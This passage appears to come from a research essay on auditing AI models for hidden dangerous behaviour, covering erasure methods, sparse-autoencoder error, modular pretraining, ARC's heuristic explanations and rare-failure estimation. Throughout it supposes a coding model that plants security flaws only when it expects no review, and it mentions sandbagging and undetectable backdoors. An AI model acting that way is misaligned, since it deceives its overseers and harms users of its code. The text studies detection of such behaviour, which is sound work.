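1. She has got the model to do its best. This takes skilled prompting, many attempts and good tools, and often some training on the task in case the model is holding back.
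2. Her tasks include the ones where the danger would show. A model that fails to hide flaws in web pages might succeed in firmware. (Even on the right tasks, N clean runs only bound the failure rate at about 3/N.)
3. Nothing makes up for the missing parts later. Self-repair during the test is harmless here, because it raises the score that she measures. The danger is an ability that returns after the test, through further training or documents that a user supplies.
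4. The cut model still works. A model that can no longer write code scores zero whether or not the mechanism survived the cut.

If an analyst removes the unexplained part of a model and treats the drop in performance as that part's contribution, self-repair makes the part look less important than it is, because other components compensate for its removal.

### Random cuts of the same size

Removing almost any part of a network damages it. The auditor can compare the effect of her removal with the effect of removing random parts of the same size, to see how much is specific to what she removed.

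Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, used this control to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. They edited the input to every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B to remove the directions that carried this information. In the control, they removed an equal number of random directions instead. The table gives the model's prediction loss in bits per byte, where lower is better.

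| Directions removed | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Random | 0.69 |
| Part of speech, using LEACE | 1.73 |
| Part of speech, using an older method (SAL) | 3.24 |

A predictor that uses only the frequency of each token would score 2.90. The older method left the model with a worse score than that, so it had destroyed much more than part-of-speech information. Belrose and colleagues point out that they would have overestimated the importance of parts of speech if they had used only this method. Similarly, an auditor using such an imprecise method could mistake general damage for the removal of a dangerous ability.

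Removing the same number of random directions may do less damage, though, because a handful of them usually carries very little of the model's activity in a space with thousands of dimensions. A fairer control would also match how far the cut moves the activations. The result would be convincing if the auditor's cut stopped the flaws and left the rest of the code intact, while matched random cuts did not stop the flaws.

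### What linear erasure guarantees

LEACE comes with an exact guarantee. Let X be the model's activations, and let the label Z be 1 for tasks that nobody will review and 0 for the rest. Write π for the share of unreviewed tasks, and μ₁ and μ₀ for the average activations in the unreviewed and reviewed groups. The covariance between activations and label is then

Cov(X, Z) = π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀)

This is zero exactly when the two groups have the same average activation, which must then equal the overall average μ. A linear classifier gives each input a score, w · x + b, and a loss function penalises scores that fit the label badly. The usual training losses are convex, and for a convex loss Jensen's inequality says that the average loss in a group is at least the loss at the group's average score:

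average loss in group z ≥ loss(w · μ + b, z)

Because the score on the right is the same for both groups, a classifier that ignored the activations and always gave this score would do at least as well. So once the covariance is zero, no linear classifier has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. Belrose and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the averages differ, some linear classifier does better than the best constant guess.

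LEACE makes the covariance zero while changing the activations as little as possible, as measured by mean squared distance. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part of the rescaled activations that correlates with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no label, with δ = μ₁ − μ₀ and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations (assumed invertible), this becomes

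r(x) = x − [δ · Σ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δ · Σ⁻¹δ)] δ

In other words, LEACE slides each point along the direction that joins the two averages. Take four equally common tasks whose activations consist of just two numbers:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Unreviewed | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Reviewed | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Reviewed | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The group averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so δ = (2, 0), and the formula reduces to r(x₁, x₂) = (x₂, x₂). Every point moves by 1, and the two groups become identical. Setting the first number to zero would also make them identical, but the mean squared distance moved would be 2 instead of 1.

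No information about review survives in this example, but it can in others. Suppose the unreviewed tasks have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the reviewed ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, yet the two numbers have the same sign exactly when nobody will review the task. A network can detect this with two ordinary units. One outputs x₁ + x₂ when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same with −(x₁ + x₂). Their outputs add up to 2 for unreviewed tasks and 0 for reviewed ones.

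The information may even be linear within one kind of task. If the second number is 1 for login code and −1 for everything else, the first number alone separates reviewed from unreviewed login code. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes erasing a concept over all inputs from erasing it within each kind of task.

The guarantee is also limited to average loss, so it doesn't rule out a successful alarm. Suppose a linear score is always 0 on reviewed tasks, while on unreviewed tasks it is −1 nine times out of ten and 9 otherwise. Both groups average 0, but an alarm that goes off at negative scores catches 90% of the unreviewed tasks with no false alarms. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about AUC, which measures ranking.

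After erasure, a linear probe trained in the usual way is bound to fail on data like that used for the erasure, so its failure doesn't show whether the model can still use the concept. To find that out, the auditor has to examine the model's behaviour. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can remove all nonlinear information about a concept without doing other damage, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the information in encrypted form.

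LEACE also needs labelled examples, so it can remove only a concept that the auditor has already named. A feature dictionary lets her measure the part of the model that nobody has named.

### Running the model on the explained part alone

To find out how much a model depends on the remainder h − ĥ, researchers replace the activations h with the dictionary's version ĥ partway through a run and see how much the prediction loss L rises. A common score compares the damage with that of zero ablation:

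recovered = 1 − (L_dictionary − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report the GPT-4 experiment that Sharkey and colleagues cite, which scored 98.2% on this measure. Gao and colleagues gave the score little weight because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a very poor explanation scores well. They preferred to express the loss as an equivalent amount of pretraining compute, which is how they got the figure of 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

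The same dictionary can score 98.2% when measured by loss and 10% when measured by compute. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the original loss is 2.00, zero ablation raises it to 12.00, and the dictionary raises it to 2.18. The dictionary avoids 98.2% of the increase caused by zero ablation. But reducing loss by the same amount takes more compute as training goes on, and the last 0.18 may have taken 90% of the total.

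Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues' results fitted a curve much better if it levelled off above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error in dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the activations could predict about half of the error, though this ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. Larger dictionaries mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

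In the middle layers, the part of the error that no linear function could predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active features per token was fixed. An auditor therefore can't count on a bigger dictionary to shrink it. This part of the error also raised the prediction loss in proportion to its size.

Both studies date from 2024, and newer figures are hard to compare with the one for GPT-4. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports scores of 0.991–0.993 on prediction loss for one layer of the model Qwen3-8B, where 1 would mean that the dictionary preserved the model's outputs exactly. The score isn't in units of training compute, and a high score can be misleading, as 98.2% was. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released dictionaries for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. They still list as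 an open problem how much dictionaries miss and how much this matters in practice.

Prediction loss can even improve when the explanation is incomplete. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), replacing a model's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction of them lowered the loss by 0.20 compared with the unaltered model. Converting that loss into training compute would make the dictionary appear to explain more than 100% of the model. However, the replacement had changed the model's predictions, and the improvements outweighed the errors it introduced.

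Explained variance is no substitute for measuring how the unexplained part affects a model's predictions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that letting more features be active at once barely changed the variance explained in Qwen3-1.7B, but generally reduced the damage to its predictions. A few unusually large activations can also distort a reconstruction score, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a separate "content" error alongside the total for 44 released dictionaries.

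### Why a small average loss can hide a rare danger

Suppose the mechanism for planting flaws affects ten tokens in a million, and removing it would raise the loss on each of them by 5. The average loss would rise by 0.00005. In the invented example above, the dictionary raised the average by 0.18, which is 3,600 times as much. The whole mechanism could be in the remainder, and we couldn't tell from the average. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about methods that compress a model's activations.

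An auditor can get a real upper bound from a different average. The KL divergence, D, measures how far the altered model's predictions for a token differ from the original's. It is never negative, so improvements on some tokens can't cancel damage on others. Markov's inequality then gives

share of tokens with D ≥ t ≤ (average D) / t

The divergence is about 5 when the original model is almost certain to write a token and the altered model gives that token a probability of 0.7%. If the average divergence is 0.01, at most 0.2% of tokens can have a divergence of 5 or more. Calculating this bound doesn't require a list of features. But 0.2% is 2,000 tokens in a million, and planted flaws could easily fit within that limit. Lowering the bound to one token in a million would require an average of 0.000005. The bound also holds only for text like the test text, and a modest sample could miss the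 rare tokens that would have raised the average.

The auditor would learn more by testing the remainder on the dangerous behaviour. She could take a model organism that plants flaws in code and replace its activations with the dictionary's reconstructions of them. If the model stops planting flaws but the rest of its code stays good, the mechanism depends on something the dictionary left out, and a search of the dictionary could easily have missed it.

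A developer could also deploy the altered model, so that the unexplained part had no influence. For GPT-4 in 2024, this would have reduced performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the pretraining compute. Someone would still have had to check the explained part and everything later layers do with it.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the main network

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning a dangerous ability. The simplest way is to filter the training data, for example by leaving out papers on virology. In 2025 Anthropic experimented with removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its pretraining data. But filtering produces one model with fixed abilities, so if a vetted biosecurity lab needs the virology, the developer has to train a second model.

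Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to get several such models from one training run. The work came from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. They call the method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every MLP layer of a transformer, so that the layer's output is

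output = core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

Each E is a module, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module is on and always learns from them, while the rest of the network learns from them only some of the time. When the model trains on general text, a random module is sometimes on, so that the core works well with or without it. After training, the developer removes the virology knowledge by setting the virology module's m to 0.

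Roland and colleagues measured the result with a "compute ratio", the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to do equally well on the subject. This is much like the GPT-4 figure. They first tested a small model on children's stories, treating four of the 48 topics as sensitive. They compared GRAM with filtering and with an unlearning method that further trains a fully trained model to make uncertain predictions on the unwanted topics. The table gives the compute ratios on the removed topics before and after a short retraining on them.

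| Method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Module switched off | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered data | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Switching off a module worked about as well as filtering the topic out of the training data. But the filtered model still scored 0.78 on topics it had never seen, because it could learn most of what it needed to predict them from other stories. Filtering out a topic therefore doesn't show that a model has no ability in it.

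The pattern was similar in an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell with size, but Roland and colleagues caution that the bigger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms. A bound on danger depends on absolute ability, because someone misusing a model can use whatever it is able to do, even if it would have done better with the data left in.

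Filtering also depends on finding all the dangerous text. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the data, the compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.85 with filtering, because unlabelled papers went into the general training set. With GRAM it was 0.60, probably because once a module specialises in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers.

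The method trades general performance against removal of sensitive topics. In the stories experiment, when researchers went from never letting the core learn from sensitive topics to always letting it, the compute ratio on general stories rose from 0.90 to 0.97, but the ratio on removed topics after retraining also rose, from 0.78 to 0.97. Overlapping subjects are even harder to separate. The coding model needs knowledge of security holes to avoid them, and the same knowledge helps it plant them. The method is even less suited to removing a tendency to plant flaws when nobody is looking, because the developer has no labelled text that teaches that tendency.

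Roland and colleagues also have not tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

### How quickly removed abilities return

In the retraining test on stories, Roland and colleagues trained each model for 75 steps on 128 short passages from each removed topic. The unlearned model closed about 89% of its gap with the ordinary model, compared with about 41% for the filtered model and about 38% for the model with modules switched off.

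The filtered model is the control. It had no earlier training on the topics, so its improvement shows how much a model can learn about them from those passages alone. The unlearned model improved much more, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still in its weights and unlearning had only suppressed it.

Prompting would be a weaker test because it can reveal only what the model will do with its current weights. A model that suppresses its knowledge may do so whatever the prompt, but a few steps of training can undo the suppression, as happened with Cedar in the sandbagging game.

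The result of a retraining test depends on how much data and compute it uses. For the 800-million-parameter model, Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens per subject, or 1.3% of the text on that subject in the training data. They say this models a limited adversary, and they expect that even filtered models would partly recover with much more data or compute. They measured average loss on ordinary text about each subject, so a model could still know a single dangerous procedure without much effect on the figures.

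An attacker may not need to retrain a model if they can supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, as a reader suggested in a LessWrong discussion of the method. The reply was that the developer of a closed model could monitor prompts for such material, and that making a model process millions of tokens of virology would at least cost an attacker more. This is a fair defence of the method as one safeguard among several, but the bound on what the model can do then also depends on the monitoring.

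Retraining the coding model could bring the flaws back even if the cut removed the mechanism, because any capable model can be trained to plant flaws. So an auditor has to compare how many training steps the cut model needs with how many a similar model that never planted flaws needs. If the cut model needs 20 and the other needs 2,000, the cut has left most of the mechanism in place. If both need 2,000, she has good evidence that the mechanism is gone. The second model is hard to find, because she would have to know already that it never had the habit.

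## Explaining all the structure behind a behaviour

An auditor who breaks the coding model into parts always has to worry about what remains unexplained. She could avoid this by accounting for everything responsible for one behaviour, such as writing sound code, without listing everything else in the model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make such accounts possible. It aims to capture all the structure behind a behaviour, meaning every regularity in the network that makes the behaviour differ from what chance would produce.

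ARC doesn't expect a person to read the result. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it to estimate what the network will do. In the comments on *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director that year, discusses a chess program that sometimes decides to play badly. Nobody would learn from the explanation that the program "isn't trying", but anyone who used it to estimate the program's chance of winning a particular game would get a lower number when the program wasn't trying, because a full explanation includes whatever makes it lose. Similarly, the auditor could estimate how likely the coding model is to put a security flaw into an unreviewed change without first guessing what might make it do so.

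She would still have to define what counts as a flaw. One commenter objected that nothing inside a model determines which outcomes are acceptable. This objection is serious for a claim like "the model does what its users intend", but less serious for "the model never adds a buffer overflow". Christiano also concedes that asking whether an investigation would find something wrong doesn't cover harm that no investigation would find.

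### Compact proofs

The strictest explanation of a behaviour is a mathematical proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote proofs about small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and on average the models were right on 99.92% of inputs. The models pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copy whatever they attend to.

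Each proof uses the model's weights to compute a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The most obvious proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter one uses the fact that attention produces a weighted mixture of the numbers it reads. For the input (12, 7, 50, 30), this proof keeps the largest number, 50, and the last number, 30, and checks inputs that combine them with only 12s or only 7s. If the model gets all of those right, it also gets the original right, so there are far fewer cases to check. The shortest proofs also replace parts of the model with simple approximations based on the mechanism.

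| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also approximate parts of the model | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees weaken because a proof has to assume the worst about every part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation", which sets those parts to whatever values would do the most damage. An explanation that fits the model better leaves less to set in this way. Proofs that relied on one attention pattern gave tighter bounds for the same amount of work when that pattern dominated the model's attention more strongly. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, with tight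 bounds indicating accuracy and short proofs indicating simplicity.

Even the 95.3% guarantee allows errors on up to 4.7% of inputs, nearly sixty times the true error rate. A guarantee that loose would be almost useless to someone worried about a coding model that plants flaws in 0.03% of tasks. The guarantee gets looser still as errors pass through more of the network. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless.

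Suppose that 10,000 unexplained components each push the output up or down by 0.01. If the directions are unrelated, the pushes mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1. If the components all push the same way, the total is 100. The auditor may be sure that they don't all push the same way, but proving it may require adding up all 10,000.

More generally, it is hard to prove that something lacks structure. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of π, whose digits look random. A good guess is that a tenth of them are zeros, but mathematicians considered a proof out of reach. ARC, which funded the work on compact proofs, concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal.

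### Presuming independence

ARC's alternative replaces the worst case with a best guess. A heuristic explanation assumes that two parts of a computation are unrelated until someone points out a relation between them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state the default as

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

They illustrate it with prime numbers. About one in nine of the whole numbers around 10,000 is prime. If the primality of x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime about one time in 85. Someone may then notice that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. This and the other known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

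The same default fails completely for x and x + 1. It again gives a probability of one in 85, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only neighbours that are both prime. The reasoning would also have given a probability of 1 to the false claim that there are infinitely many such pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The probabilities in a heuristic argument cover the chance that the numbers happen to behave unusually, but not the possibility that someone will notice a connection that overturns the argument.

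Interpretability researchers already reason this way. If a curve-detecting neuron in an image model feeds into a later curve-detecting neuron, they usually conclude that the first helps activate the second, without proving that no other neuron cancels its effect. The default can also be more accurate than a proof. ARC's heuristic explanation of the model that outputs the largest of several numbers uses much the same analysis as the 95.3% proof, but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. ARC reports that its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did.

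For an absence argument, though, it is dangerous to presume by default that two things are unrelated. Suppose the coding model judges that nobody will check in 5% of tasks, and its code has a security flaw in 1% of tasks. If the two are unrelated, they coincide in 0.05% of tasks. If the model only writes flaws when it judges that nobody will check, they coincide in 1%, which is twenty times as often. An explanation that left out this link would treat the two as unrelated and give the lower figure. The conclusion can therefore be no more reliable than the search for structure behind it.

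Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that could take a claim and a set of arguments and return a sensible estimate. They listed six properties it should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and in 2022 knew of no program with all six. They left out one attractive property, that each valid argument should improve the estimate, because true facts can mislead. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof made the estimate worse. Someone who chooses which true facts to present can usually mislead the program on purpose, so an auditor would want to know who or what selected the structure in the explanation.

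### Counting surprise in bits

She also needs some way to tell when the search for structure is complete. ARC's proposal is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much of a behaviour still looks like coincidence. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin that lands heads carries one. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

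The first part counts the coincidences an explanation relies on. This prevents anyone from explaining a behaviour just by listing coincidences.

ARC analyses an example circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed into two halves built from AND, OR and NOT gates, and a final gate combines them. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

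With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits of surprise. The explanation can start with the final gate, an OR, which outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Specifying OR takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. Each TRUE then carries log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise, or about 106 bits for all 256.

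The next step is to explain the NOT gates. Every connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. Checking the 15 pairs takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than they would by chance, which raises the probability of a TRUE from 75% to about 78%.

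Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Checking these seven pairs takes seven bits. Given this swap and the pattern of NOTs, De Morgan's laws of logic imply that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so the final OR must output TRUE and no surprise remains.

| What the explanation covers | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
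|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the swapped ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOTs lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the full explanation requires it. An automated search that kept only discoveries with a clear immediate benefit could easily have dropped the pattern and never reached 23. A large network might contain many such patterns.

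The test of completeness compares an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the behaviour took 23 bits of selection to produce and the explanation has a total surprise of 107 bits, the explanation is missing some structure. If the two figures match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC could apply the test here because it had built the circuit itself. It chose the top half at random, made a negated copy for the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR. This fixed 23 yes-or-no choices (one for the final gate, seven for other gates and 15 for pairs of connections), which equals the last explanation's total surprise.

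An explanation can pass the test without providing insight. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, a list of those facts may be the best explanation, and ARC would accept it as complete. The test still suits an auditor who wants to know whether an explanation leaves anything out, which ordinary interpretability offers no good way to check. But to apply it, she would need to know how much optimisation went into the coding model's behaviour. The number of bits in the model's weights gives an upper limit, though for a large model that limit could be far too high to be informative.

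### Models with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, to show how far anyone is from a full explanation. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The family ARC has studied most consists of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and are trained to find the position of the second-largest number.

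The smallest model that ARC describes has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. Its answer depends on whether

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

is positive or negative, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are always positive, but their values differ between six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four regions, the model is right as long as a particular one of the two coefficients is larger. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. The mismatch leaves two thin slivers of inputs that the model gets wrong, and the size of the slivers gives the error rate.

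ARC counts the surprise of this explanation as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and the rough size of four of them
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the first four regions
- 22 bits for the close match in the other two, at 11 bits each

The total is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise remaining. ARC thinks this plausibly equals the optimisation that went into the model, since training probably had to tune the matching coefficients. ARC is "relatively comfortable" in claiming full understanding. So even for a model with 10 parameters, the estimate of how much optimisation went into it is an informed guess.

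The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps the network runs, so checking every region quickly becomes impractical, and the explanation would soon take more bits than the weights. For a model with 32 parameters, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries among the weights. ARC thinks it more or less understands this model, but is less sure.

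The 432-parameter model reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that one of its 16 neurons approximately tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Another tracks how much the most recent number raised that maximum. Three more neurons build on these two. One computes how far the most recent number falls short of the largest so far, and the other two do the same but each leave a different earlier number out of the maximum. ARC used the idea of leaving out one number at a time to hand-design a network that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC couldn't interpret, and the small errors in each approximation added up. ARC could not use what it knew to estimate the model's accuracy well, so it counts the model as unexplained.

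Five neurons with clear functions and a working imitation would be a success by the usual standards of interpretability. But an auditor is looking for failures. If she stopped there, she would have a plausible explanation of how the model finds the right answer, but not of why it fails on one input in twenty.

Later in 2026, Christiano wrote that explaining the *AlgZoo* models would still be "a huge milestone". A commenter replied that their own tool had already computed the 432-parameter model's accuracy exactly from its weights, as 95.3019%. The code was private, and the figure matched an estimate from random sampling to every digit given. An estimate from a million random inputs would normally be off by about 0.02 percentage points, so the perfect match suggests that the tool sorted the errors in that particular sample into types rather than deducing how often they occur.

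### Christiano's two bets

Christiano says ARC's plan rests mainly on two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to be true, is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. Mathematicians and physicists are often surprised by the result of a computation, but in essentially every case someone has eventually explained it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this belief the "no coincidence principle". On this view, a language model is only quantitatively more complex than the systems people have already explained.

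The history is encouraging but not a fair sample, because mathematicians choose problems they hope to understand, while training doesn't select for networks we can understand. Christiano himself points out that nobody can predict how often GPT-5.6 solves a simple kind of maths problem except by running it. The first bet is also only that an explanation exists, which doesn't help an auditor who can't find it.

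The second bet is that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than producing it. If so, developers could find explanations by the same kind of automated search that finds the weights. Christiano calls this bet much riskier and puts the odds at less than 50-50. ARC's earlier *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives a reason for hope. Once there is a formal definition of an explanation, finding one becomes a search with a clear measure of success. If the explanation also has no more parameters than the model, a computer could search for both together, adjusting the explanation slightly for each small change to the weights.

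ARC found a counterexample to the simplest version of this argument in Conway's Game of Life, where a few rules determine which squares on a grid switch on or off. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity on the grid may require describing a particular pattern of 250 squares, so an explanation can be larger than the system it explains. ARC responded that a pattern only matters if it arises often enough, in which case a search that used as much computation as the simulation would also find it. ARC said it had neither a strong argument that this works in the worst case nor a compelling counterexample.

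The methods developed so far are far from handling a trained language model. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports good estimates of the average output of simple networks with random weights, obtained without running the networks. ARC regards this as part of the "base case" of its plan and has yet to handle the changes made by training. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* reports that the methods break down as networks get deeper.

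Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. To achieve them, ARC would need methods that work automatically on models trained on real-world data, not just on small networks, and that answer questions nobody could settle by sampling. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

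Those odds can justify the research. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup. But a developer who must decide this year whether to release the coding model can't base that decision on ARC's research. One critic who commented on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* wanted a less ambitious version that would test and improve the assumptions behind statistical analyses of models. This version might help the developer sooner, since she already relies on such assumptions whenever she treats the unexplained part of a model as noise.

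### Building the explanation during training

Some explanations may be impossible to find after training. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes a theoretical result that, under worst-case assumptions, someone can plant a behaviour in a model that nobody could feasibly detect from the finished weights. ARC replies that a developer can also watch the whole training process. In ARC's own theoretical construction, the attacker hides the behaviour with a secret key, and anyone with the key could easily find it. A full record of training might similarly reveal a behaviour that can't be detected from the weights alone.

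ARC therefore wants to build the explanation during training, using a second algorithm that updates it at each step as the weights change. If this took as much computing time as the training itself, it would double the total, which ARC calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". Developers racing against competitors might not accept the extra computing time. An outside auditor who receives only the finished coding model can't build the explanation this way unless the developer kept enough records to replay the training.

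Watching the training doesn't ensure that the explanation will include the danger. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the objection that scheming contributes nothing to a model's performance, so an explanation of that performance could leave it out. ARC would need a method that reliably explained scheming without wasting effort on everything else in a model that doesn't affect performance.

How serious this is for the coding model depends on why it writes sound code. If it does so because it expects a review, an explanation of the sound code has to include that expectation, and the auditor can use it to predict what happens when no review is coming. Christiano describes a case of this kind, in which a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. But suppose the model writes sound code out of ordinary skill and has a separate mechanism that adds a flaw when it sees a particular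 customer's name. If that name never came up in the tasks the auditor asked ARC's algorithm to explain, the mechanism did nothing there, and the explanation could match the optimisation behind the sound code bit for bit without including the mechanism.

ARC's thinking has developed since the objection was made. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says the earlier public discussions miss much of what is now central, and someone who had returned to ARC commented under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that ARC had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than in 2025. To test those answers, researchers could train a network the size of the 32-parameter model with a rule that makes it fail on one rare kind of input, build the explanation from ordinary inputs alone, and check whether the explanation predicts the failure.

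## Using explanations to estimate rare failures and flag unusual causes

ARC hopes that algorithms will use its explanations to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, even if that is too rare to show up in any practical number of trials. It also hopes the algorithms will use them to flag inputs on which the model's behaviour looks normal but has an unusual cause. Neither task requires anyone to name every mechanism in the model.

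### How often a catastrophe detector would fire

Suppose an auditor has a detector that reads each change the coding model writes and outputs 1 if the change contains a planted flaw and 0 otherwise. The detector could be a group of trusted language models that checks each change slowly and carefully. She wants to know the detector's average output over all the tasks the model might get, which is the probability of a planted flaw. If she runs N tasks without an alarm, she can conclude only that this average is probably below 3/N.

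ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowledge of structure could do better. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only when three conditions hold together. Each holds for one output in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. Then

P(alarm) = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Measuring this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs of the model. Measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million, or fewer if the auditor can also deduce how often each condition holds.

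The estimate depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. Suppose that in one of every thousand cases where a condition holds, a hidden trigger has made all three hold. The probability of an alarm is then about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. In three million runs, each condition would hold about three times, and all three would almost certainly never hold together. The measurements therefore can't confirm that the conditions are independent, so the auditor has to infer it from the explanation of the model.

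Estimating the probability of a failure without observing one could help with evaluation awareness. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest choosing a distribution of inputs wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model might meet in deployment. The auditor estimates how often the model would fail across this distribution, without having to produce an input that the model mistakes for real use.

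If genuine deployment tasks make up a billionth of the distribution, and the coding model plants flaws in 2.5% of them, the overall rate is 2.5 in 100 billion. The detector's false alarms would have to be even rarer. Wu and Hilton accept that a catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that a model could never meet the definition by accident.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's target for such estimates is the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that an estimate deduced from a model's structure can always be at least as good as one from random sampling that uses the same amount of compute.

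Let M be the model followed by the detector, and split each input into a context c and the remaining details x. For the coding model, c might be a customer's codebase and x a task in it. The principle says that every architecture has an estimator G, and every set of weights has an explanation π about as long as the weights or shorter. Given the weights, π and a context c, G estimates M's average output over x. For any tolerance ε, it satisfies three conditions:

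1. **Runtime:** G takes no longer than running M on 1/ε² inputs, up to a constant factor.
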